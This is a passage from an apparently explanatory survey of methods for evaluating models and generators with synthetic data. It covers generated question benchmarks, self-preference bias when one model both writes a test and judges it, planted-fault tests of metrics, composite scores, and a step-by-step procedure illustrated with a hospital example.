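| Model tested | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
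| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. On DROP the scores rose by 17 to 24 points, but the ranking of the models didn't change. On CondaQA the scores rose less, but GPT-4o went from last place to first. A test with more accurate scores can therefore rank models less accurately.

The CondaQA reversal may be partly due to chance. Llama fell from first to last on a stricter score, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. But the percentages for that score seem to come from only about 43 sets of passages, so each has a standard error of 7 or 8 points.

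It is also unclear why the generated questions were easier. The original CondaQA questions were longer, and the generated ones may have followed patterns that are easy for models. Gill and colleagues wonder whether their step-by-step prompts, which made the questions valid, also made them simpler. They dropped generated questions on which fewer than two of three annotators agreed, which may have removed some hard ones. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2024, and current models may well write harder questions.

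### Questions written from documents

Majurski and Matuszek (2025) obtained better results in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* by giving the question writer a source that the tested models couldn't see. Their program splits a document into sections, then has a language model list the topics in each section and write one question per topic, with an answer and a justification. A hard question is easier to write with the document at hand than to answer from memory.

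They tried this on 12 collections that already had human-written questions, and ran 13 models on both the human-written and the synthetic questions. The Pearson correlation compares the models' scores on each collection, while the Spearman correlation compares only how the models rank.

| Question writer | Pearson, multiple choice | Spearman, multiple choice | Spearman, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
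| Five models combined | 0.743 | 0.907 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.823 | 0.923 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.797 | 0.434 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.276 | 0.753 | 0.456 |

GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. More generally, longer questions tended to be easier, probably because the extra detail hinted at the answer. More capable models did not necessarily write better tests, and GPT-4.1 was worse at it than several smaller models.

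Majurski and Matuszek report that their findings hold for both question formats, but the ranking of models was clearly less reliable with open-ended questions. The 13 models ranged from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, which makes them easier to rank than models of similar ability. Llama 4 Maverick may have had an advantage, because it also rewrote the human questions and supplied most of their wrong answer options. The researchers say using other models for the rewriting made little difference.

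In a harder trial, they used open textbooks to imitate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam for language models. The Pearson correlation with the original was 0.78, although the two tests did not cover the same topics. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found 111 entirely correct. Because about 7.5% of the questions have faults, differences between models that score above 90% mean little. They say the method is not yet suitable for testing the most capable models.

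### Rankings that survive and rankings that don't

Whether a generated test preserves a ranking depends partly on what the developer is ranking. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection for relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. For each of four collections, they compared about 100 human questions with 100 written by GPT-4o. Two collections were public. The other two held documents from the software company Pega, and their human questions came from real users.

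They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When they varied only the search settings, such as how many passages the system retrieved, the tests mostly agreed. The average τ was 0.84 for one measure of answer quality and 0.67 for two others. Four settings make only six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means the tests agreed on five of the six.

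Van Elburg and colleagues kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models as answer writers. Results on the generated questions agreed poorly with results on users' questions. The agreement varied between collections and measures, and was sometimes negative. The generated questions were simpler and more specific than users' questions, which may have changed which model's style of answer scored best. GPT-4o generated the questions and was also among the models tested, so the test may have favoured it. The study did not separate these explanations.

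The best passage in the search results was usually enough to answer a generated question, but human questions often needed several passages. A developer who relied on the generated test could therefore underestimate how many passages the system needs to retrieve.

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a more recent test on a different task, sorting library documents. The benchmark contains 62,899 documents, each written by one of 25 language models to an assigned subject, genre and audience. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models by how well they supported subject classification, then repeated the ranking on two human-written collections: passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and records from university library catalogues.

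The Spearman correlation with the synthetic ranking was 0.870 for the Gutenberg passages and 0.765 for the catalogue records, compared with 0.958 between the two human collections. These figures are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96 for the catalogue records. Still, a developer could use the synthetic documents to make a shortlist.

The scores themselves were much higher on the synthetic documents than on the other two collections. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.88 when trained and tested on the synthetic documents, 0.51 when trained and tested on Gutenberg, and 0.56 when trained and tested on the catalogue records. It scored 0.32 when trained on the synthetic documents and tested on Gutenberg. Synthetic text is not the only cause of the low score across collections, because a classifier trained on Gutenberg scored 0.21 on the catalogue records.

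The synthetic score is high partly because the documents give away their labels. In the first 200 words, 19% of them name their own subject class, compared with 6% of Gutenberg passages. But deleting all words related to the labels lowered the average score on the synthetic documents by only 3.4 points and hardly changed the ranking. Instructing one writing model to avoid the topic words cut the share of documents that used them from 82% to 4%, but a judge that did not know which prompt had produced each document found that the documents covered their topics less well.

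Bommarito could check the rankings only for subjects, because the human collections lacked comparable labels for genre and audience. On some of those other tasks, every embedding model scored close to chance, and a test that is too hard for all the models can't rank them.

### Bias towards the model that wrote the test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked three models to write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three then translated every text into English, and each model judged the translations of the texts it had written. Xu and colleagues measured favouritism by

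bias = average rank a model gives itself − average rank the other models give it

The three models are ranked from 1 (best) to 3, so a negative value means a model favours itself. An independent program also graded the translations, to separate the two roles.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writes the test and judges the answers | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

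When models both wrote the test texts and judged the translations, each ranked itself first on average. At most one of them can be the best translator, so at least two of these tests gave the wrong winner. Most of Claude's bias seems to come from judging, while GPT-4.1's bias was nearly as large when it only wrote the texts as when it did both.

The bias probably arises because models write in a narrow, repetitive way in languages they handle poorly, and each model translates its own patterns better than a rival's. Phrases repeated over and over in 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba. The bias was much smaller, at most 0.15 in either direction, when the models wrote English texts for translation into Aymara or Bemba. Xu and colleagues also generated 200 texts per language and kept the 50 least alike, which reduced the bias by 0.04 to 0.10 compared with a random 50 but did not eliminate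 it. The models' rankings agreed much more closely when they ranked weaker open-weight models instead of one another.

*Silencer* (2025) divides the bias into familiar wording, familiar subjects and wrong answers in the key, and finds that wrong answers contribute most. Suppose model A writes a test and gets 5% of the answers in the key wrong. When A takes the test, it repeats those mistakes and gets credit for them, while model B answers the same questions correctly and gets none. If both are right on 90% of the other questions, A scores 90.5% and B scores 85.5%, although A's true accuracy is 85.5% and B's is 90.5%. An error rate of 5% is realistic, given the 7.5% that Majurski and Matuszek found in their textbook questions.

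Bommarito found no such favouritism in a smaller comparison. Four language models sorted the synthetic library documents by subject, and their accuracy on documents from their own model family ranged from 5.3 points lower to 2.7 points higher than on other documents. This may be because the subjects were fixed before any model started writing, so a writer's mistakes could not enter the answer key in the same way. Developers who compare models can reduce the risk of favouritism by having several models write the questions, and by getting the answers from people or from a program that can check them.

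### Tests for agents that use tools

A tool-using agent is a language model that completes a task by calling functions, such as a hotel search or a calendar. A test case for one includes a series of instructions, the correct calls and the final answer, and any of these can be wrong. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, propose a set of measures for comparing synthetic cases with real ones:

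- Validity is the share of cases in which the recorded calls and answers do what the instructions ask, usually according to a language-model judge.
- Fidelity covers wording, how often each tool appears, how many calls a case needs, and which tool tends to follow which. It also includes precision and recall, computed on embeddings of the text.
- Diversity includes the Vendi score, exp(−Σ vᵢ log vᵢ), where the vᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between cases, divided by the number of cases. It is 1 if all cases are identical and equals the number of cases if they have nothing in common.
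- Two further fidelity measures run several agents on both sets, and compare the agents' success rates and their order.

Three existing benchmarks of 200 to 260 cases served as the real data and were damaged in controlled ways. Blanking out words in the instructions and having a language model fill the gaps lowered precision from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the share of blanks rose to 90%, but diversity improved. Filling the dataset with copies of one case left precision almost perfect but lowered recall and diversity. Replacing correct calls and answers with wrong ones lowered validity in proportion to the share replaced.

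The agents ranked in much the same order even when the blanks had greatly changed which tools the cases required. This could mean that a synthetic test can rank agents correctly even if it has little resemblance to real cases. But the study used only three agents, with about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones were better on almost any task. The result is therefore weak evidence that a synthetic test can help a developer choose between two similar agents.

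Wang and colleagues also show how the measures could help repair a benchmark. They took a benchmark of requests for tourist attractions, removed 90% of the cases for half of the attraction types, and then tried to restore the variety.

| Dataset | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the removal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Attraction words swapped | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| New cases by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
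| New cases by GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The original benchmark had a diversity of 0.72. Swapping words was quick but produced contradictions, such as a request for sports followed by a question about museums. GPT-4o mini gave the best balance. The fidelity score of 1.00 after the removal suggests that fidelity was measured against the reduced dataset, so a high score partly reflects how closely the synthetic data repeats that dataset's gaps. The hospital would have the same problem if its real sample contained no rare patients.

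### Small subgroups

The case for synthetic test data is strongest when a group has too few real members to test on. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. A real sample has no bias but can have a large variance. If a model is right for 90% of patients in a group, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 9.5 points with 10 real patients and 3 points with 100. A very large synthetic sample with a bias of 5 points would therefore be more accurate than the sample of 10 real patients but less accurate than the sample of 100.

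van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, train a generator on the real test set and have it produce many more members of each small group. This adds no new information, but the generator can learn general patterns from the whole test set and apply them to the group. Unlike the synthetic test sets described earlier that made synthetic-trained models look too good, these test a model trained on real data.

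The estimates were compared with the model's accuracy on a much larger real sample, using five tables of medical and financial data. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 points with synthetic data and 20.3 points with the real test set alone. The improvement is considerable, but the remaining error is still too large for many decisions.

The method also did well when the population changed. The researchers trained models on US cancer patients and estimated their accuracy on British ones, using only a few facts about the British patients. The estimates were off by an average of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.258 when the researchers simply used the US test set.

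Borrowing patterns from the rest of the data works only if the small group follows them. If patients with the rare disease respond differently to treatment, a generator that has seen few of them may give them the responses typical of other patients, and model Y would look much better than it is. van Breugel and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training several generators and measuring how much their results differ. In their tests, this gave narrower and more reliable intervals than resampling the real data. But comparing generators can't reveal a mistake they all share. They also warn that the method may fail when a group has only a handful of real members. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the same general approach when the real test set is small and fixed.

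The intensive-care study reports similar gains for its 32 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity. Its best generator gave a closer estimate than a small real sample in 72% to 84% of subgroups, depending on the task. For predicting deaths in one database, the average error in AUC fell from 0.142 to 0.081.

However, this comparison favours the synthetic data. The researchers split each subgroup's real patients into a small sample and a large one, and treated the score on the large sample as the true score. The generator had been trained on both. A hospital could train such a generator only if it had the large sample, in which case it could test on that sample directly. The 2023 study is fairer in this respect, because its generator was trained only on the small test set.

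### Correcting scores with a small real sample

Prediction-powered inference uses a few expensive, reliable measurements to correct many cheap, unreliable ones. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model's answers are correct. People grade L answers, and a language-model judge grades those and U others. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

estimate = (λ/U) Σ g(Wⱼ) + (1/L) Σ (Zⱼ − λ g(Wⱼ))

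Here g(Wⱼ) is the judge's grade for answer j and Zⱼ is the human grade. The first sum runs over the answers that only the judge graded, and the second over those that people graded too. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

For example, suppose the judge accepts 92% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, it accepts 93% and people accept 85%, so its rate is 8 points too high. With λ = 1, the estimate is 92% − 8% = 84%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased.

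The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's grades and the human ones. With the best λ and a very large number of judged answers,

effective sample size = L / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 human grades are worth about 270, and with 0.9 they are worth about 1,050. A high rate of agreement is not enough, because if 95% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with people 95% of the time but adds no information.

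*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that uninformative predictions bring no gain, and warns that developers who treat machine grades as human grades will plan studies that are too small. The usual confidence intervals also become unreliable when there are few human grades. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of evaluation, suggests resampling methods for such cases.

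The method corrects synthetic grades, not synthetic questions or patients. *PERRY* (2025) points out that it assumes a large set of real inputs that merely lack labels, and that generated inputs need a different approach. If the first sum runs over synthetic inputs instead, the average result is

true value + λ × (judge's average on synthetic inputs − judge's average on real inputs)

Suppose the hospital uses patients from the omitting generator in the first sum, with λ = 1 and a judge that is always right. The estimates are then 95% for model X and 95.2% for model Y, the same as without the correction. The 200 human-checked cases correct only the judge's mistakes, and since the judge makes none, they don't change the estimates to account for the missing patients.

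The hospital could also estimate the gap between real and synthetic scores from comparable earlier cases, as *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* does for survey questions and similar tasks. It would score older models on both kinds of data and subtract the average gap from X's and Y's synthetic scores. But the gap is 0.05 points for X and 0.45 points for Y, so a correction learned from models like X would still put Y ahead.

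If the hospital knows which patients the generator omits, it can use each kind of data where it is reliable. It could test both models on 100,000 synthetic common patients and on its 100 real held-out patients with the rare disease, then weight the results 99% and 1%. The expected scores would then be correct, at 94.95% and 94.75%. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance of choosing the wrong model falls below 1%, compared with about 14% when testing on the 10,000 real patients alone.

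## Testing the metrics with planted faults

Evaluators can find out which faults a metric misses by planting faults in real data. They damage real records in a known way, score them as if a generator had produced them, and check how the score changes. The omitting and copying generators are planted faults of this kind.

The score should move in the right direction, and by more as the damage grows. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a new distance for images, states this formally:

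Δ(s₁) < Δ(s₂) whenever s₁ < s₂

where Δ(s) is the metric's response to damage of severity s. The response should also be large enough to notice. Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, use a rule that covers both direction and size. They score a set of real images against other real images, damage the first set, and score it again. They usually repeat this with 20 random selections, and count the fault as detected only if:

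- the median change is in the right direction;
- a 95% interval for that median excludes zero;
- the median change exceeds 95% of the chance deviations between undamaged sets.

The last condition is needed because a change can be perfectly consistent and still be too small to notice in practice.

### OmniSynth

Zhu, Doremus and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSynth*, used planted faults to test a whole evaluation package. The package scores health tables on fidelity, utility, privacy and missingness (how well the synthetic data reproduces the real pattern of missing values). They used a small diabetes table with only numerical columns and a larger table of emergency department visits with numerical and categorical columns. They started with an exact copy of the real records and damaged it in up to 14 ways. They repeated each scenario 100 times at each of three sample sizes per table, from 100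 to 10,000 records.

| Planted fault | Desired response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then moderate noise | Fidelity falls | Fell at each step |
| An artificial correlation between two columns | Correlation metric falls | Hardly moved |
| 10%, 20%, then 30% of values missing at random | Missingness score falls | Fell at each step |
| More noise in copied records | Privacy rises | Most privacy metrics flat; overall privacy score fell |

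The correlation metric missed the fault in the one scenario designed to test it, probably because it averages over all pairs of columns. A table with nine columns has 36 pairs, so if one correlation changes by 0.5 and the others stay the same, the average changes by only 0.014. An evaluator who reported the largest change as well as the average would see the fault.

Some of the flat privacy results are reasonable. One metric counts exact matches, and once a little noise has removed them all, more noise can't change the count. The fall in the overall privacy score is harder to defend, since noisier copies reveal less about the original patients. The score probably fell because the two privacy metrics that did respond both measure how easy it is to tell synthetic records from real ones. One of them is called membership inference, but it trains a random forest to separate real from synthetic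 records, as one of the package's fidelity metrics does. Noise makes the records easier to separate, which lowers the privacy score, so an exact copy would do well on this metric.

Zhu and colleagues count three of their four new missingness metrics as successes. The fourth compares how predictable the missing values are in the real and synthetic tables. It scored 0 in nearly every missingness scenario because the real tables had no missing values, which was a flaw in the test as much as in the metric.

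The same damage also produced different scores in the two tables, so a pass mark that works for one table may not work for another. Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing scores only between synthetic datasets made from the same real data.

Their scenarios do not include the hospital's problem, because none removes a group of patients or mixes a few copies into otherwise new records. They also treat an exact copy as the ideal for fidelity, so a fresh sample of real patients would score lower.

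### Planted faults in images and text

Seyfarth and colleagues planted faults in lung CT scans and chest X-rays, including blur, distorted organs, dropped groups and copied images. No metric detected all 233 combinations of fault and severity. Dropped groups were hard to detect in both kinds of image. None of the general metrics reliably detected copies, though a detector built to find copies did find exact ones.

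Switching the network that supplied the image features changed whether a metric detected a fault, or how severe the fault had to be to be detected, in 38% of the CT comparisons and 61% of the X-ray ones. An evaluator who changes the network therefore has to test the metric again.

Combining metrics helped in some cases. FID alone predicted how much of the variety in the CT scans was missing with an R² of −0.10, which is worse than always guessing the average. Adding a measure of variety raised the R² to 0.73. Seyfarth and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it probably exaggerates the usual benefit.

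Some scores improve when the data get worse. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of patients with three different arrangements of an artery. FID, KID and MMD all improved when they removed the scans with the rarest arrangement, about 20% of the total. All three also improved when they replaced up to 45% of the images with copies of training images. Recall gave some indication of the missing group, and authenticity fell sharply when copies were added.

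Deo and colleagues also estimated how accurately an existing model could outline blood vessels in the scans. The estimated score was 0.907 for undamaged images, 0.904 without the rarest group and 0.909 with 45% copies. Like TRTS, this score can't detect a missing group, but it was more sensitive to local damage. When they blurred the edges of tumours, the corresponding score for outlining tumours fell from 0.948 to 0.845, while nearly all the image metrics stayed the same.

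When the data is text, a language model can add the faults. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses texts damaged this way to rank evaluation metrics, and checks whether human judgements give the same ranking. Rewording the model's instructions for damaging the texts made little difference.

### How an overall score hides a failure

Many packages combine their metrics into one number. *Beyond Marginals* (Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi, 2026) proposes such a score for databases with several tables. Single columns count for 25%, relations between columns for 20%, links between tables for 15%, usefulness for training for 20%, privacy for 10%, and unusual cases for 10%.

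On a shopping database, the generator ClavaDDPM scored 75.9 out of 100 overall. It scored 97.6 for links between tables but only 50.0 for training and 52.5 for privacy, both below the pass marks. Another generator, RSDG, scored 76.0 overall and 79.5 for training. A developer who saw only the overall scores would think the two generators were equally good.

Both of the hospital's broken generators would lose few points under this kind of score. The copying generator would get 0 for privacy, but privacy is worth only 10 points, so the generator could still score up to 90. The check for rare categories is one of seven in the part for unusual cases, so it is worth about 1.4 points. It also applies only to categories below 1%, so it would skip a disease that affects exactly 1% of patients. OmniSynth has a similar problem. It weights its four parts equally by default, so an exact copy of the patients'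 records could score about 0.75 out of 1 even with a privacy score of 0.

Changing the weights can't fully solve this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average can favour the system that is worse on the part that matters most. Suppose that part has weight w. System A scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 − w. System B scores b on everything, so its average is b. A has the higher average whenever b is above 0 but below 1 − w. With a weight of 10%, A would beat a system that scored 0.89 on every part. The paper recommends setting a minimum for each critical part first, then using the average only to rank the systems that meet every minimum, which seems right.

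Simple baselines can make an overall score easier to interpret. Chapelle and Sedki (2026), in *Sequential versus fully conditional specification for tree-based synthesis of health data*, average a fidelity score and a privacy score, each rescaled so that two naive methods score 0 and 1. One method redraws real records at random, exactly as the copying generator does, and gets 1 for fidelity and 0 for privacy. The other draws each column independently and gets 0 for fidelity and 1 for privacy. Both methods therefore average 0.5.

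They tested eight kinds of generator on six medical tables. On four of the tables, the best average was between 0.505 and 0.532, hardly better than either naive method. Without the baselines, a reader might have taken 0.53 for a moderately good score. Such a generator is not necessarily as bad as the copying one, though, because an average near 0.5 could also come from moderate fidelity with moderate privacy.

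*Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) keeps risk and usefulness separate, and checks whether the metrics within each measure much the same thing. It uses Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when several measures rise and fall together. This check is sensible, but its result depends on the generators tested. If none of them copies records, two privacy metrics might agree closely even though only one of them could detect copying.

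Two overall scores can also disagree about the same data. *PSyGenTAB* (2026) compares two generators using an open-source quality score and a commercial one, and reports that the scores favour different strengths.

### Official guidance

There is still little official guidance on evaluating synthetic data. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data*, standards for synthetic data in language-model training remain underdeveloped. The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention synthetic data. Its Article 10 sets quality requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems.

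The more detailed advice comes from public agencies and research bodies, and it mostly warns against relying on one number. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, asks evaluators to look beyond overall scores to subgroups and rare events, and to allow for randomness in generation. It also asks them to explain what their metrics fail to measure. Planted faults can help evaluators identify these gaps. In Australia, Digital Health CRC's *Evaluating Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Health Data* is an appendix to the draft *SynD Synthetic Health Data Governance Framework*. The appendix states that "no single metric or score is sufficient" and that the intended use should drive the evaluation.

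Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have built a toolkit on similar principles, though it is not regulatory guidance. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) report separate results for six dimensions of medical image data in *Beyond Fidelity* and deliberately do not combine them. One result is the share of synthetic images that break at least one known rule, such as a limit on the shape of a cell.

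The toolkit could catch the hospital's omission because one of its measures of coverage is variance, and losing the rare patients would lower the variance of the blood marker by about 20%. Its measure of consistency between subgroups is less useful because it compares how complete the subgroups' records are, not how realistic they are.

### A procedure

An evaluator can combine these ideas into seven steps:

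1. State what the data is for, and which faults would make it unfit for that use.
2. Set aside held-out records before fitting the generator.
3. Score real records against other real records many times, to find the best attainable value of each metric and its chance variation.
4. Plant the faults from step 1 in real records at several severities. Include an omitted group and a set of copies.
5. Keep only the metrics that respond in the right direction and by more than chance, and make sure that at least one responds to each fault.
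6. Score the synthetic data, and report each metric separately, by group and with its uncertainty.
7. Score simple baselines in the same way, such as redrawn real records and independently drawn columns.

In step 1, the hospital might name two unacceptable faults: omitting patients with the rare disease and publishing a real patient's record. Steps 3 and 4 do not involve the generator, so the hospital can split its 20,000 real records at random as often as it likes. To plant the omission, it would replace the patients with the rare disease in one half with patients who don't have it, then score that half against the other. The copying test needs three sets of about 6,700 records each, to stand in for the training data, the synthetic data and the held-out data.

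The planted faults should include small ones, such as 10, 100 and then 1,000 near copies. Before the test, the hospital should also write down how it expects the metrics to respond, as Simionescu and Costa did for their planted faults, so that it can't explain away a failure afterwards.

Reporting by group creates a risk of false alarms. If an evaluator tests 32 independent subgroups at the 5% level and none is faulty, the chance that at least one looks faulty is about 81%. A stricter significance level for each group reduces this risk but makes faults in small groups even harder to detect.

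In step 7, a good generator should beat independently drawn columns on fidelity and redrawn records on privacy. The redrawn records also help check the metrics, because if they score better than fresh real data on a metric, that metric rewards copying.

The next table shows roughly how many records each score needs to detect the hospital's two faults. Unless a cell states otherwise, the score needs that many real records and the same number of synthetic ones. This gives at least about an 80% chance of detecting the fault, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. "No" means the score would not reveal the fault with any practical number of records.

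| Score | Omitting generator | Copying generator |
|---|---|---|
| Count of rare patients | 300 synthetic records | No |
| pMSE ratio, disease column only | About 300 | No |
| TSTR, rare patients only | 2,000 test records, 20 of them rare | No |
| Squared Fréchet distance, blood marker | About 2,000 | No |
| Coverage, k = 5 | Several thousand | Several hundred |
| TSTR, all patients | About 14,000 test records | No |
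| KS distance, blood marker | About 40,000 | No |
| Accuracy of a two-sample test | About 62,000 test records | Only through duplicate rows |
| Precision or density | No | No |
| DCR, 5th percentile | No | A few dozen |
| Exact matches with training data | No | 1 synthetic record |

Coverage is the only score here that reliably detects both faults, but a low value does not show which one is present. More specific tests, such as counting rare patients and searching for copies, would detect both faults with a few hundred records, while the general scores need thousands or miss one of the faults.

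Some of these scores would work less well in practice, because the example assumes that the hospital knows which disease to look for, that the rare patients have unusual blood marker values, and that the copies are exact.

### Faults nobody planted

Planted faults test a metric only against problems that somebody thought of. A hospital that planted only copied records, for example, might keep a metric that misses leaks like the one in the synthetic census records, which exposed one person's birthplace without copying that person's record. Planting more kinds of faults helps, but a metric that detects all of them may still miss others. The same limit applies to tests on artificial distributions and to the faults that Wang and colleagues planted in test cases for agents.

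Real generators can also have several faults whose effects on a score partly cancel out. Seyfarth and colleagues planted each fault separately, as most studies do. Suppose the generator that omits rare patients also added random noise to the blood marker, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The noise would restore the spread that the marker lost when those patients were omitted. The squared Fréchet distance would fall from 0.016 to 0.0025, so data with two faults would score much better than data with one. An evaluator should therefore plant some faults together, especially pairs that push a score in opposite directions.

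For very small groups, the shortage of real records limits every test. If the rare disease affected 0.1% of patients, the hospital's held-out data would contain about 10 such patients, too few to measure a model's accuracy on them reliably. The hospital would have to find more real patients, perhaps by pooling records with other hospitals, or ask specialists in the disease to review the synthetic cases one by one.
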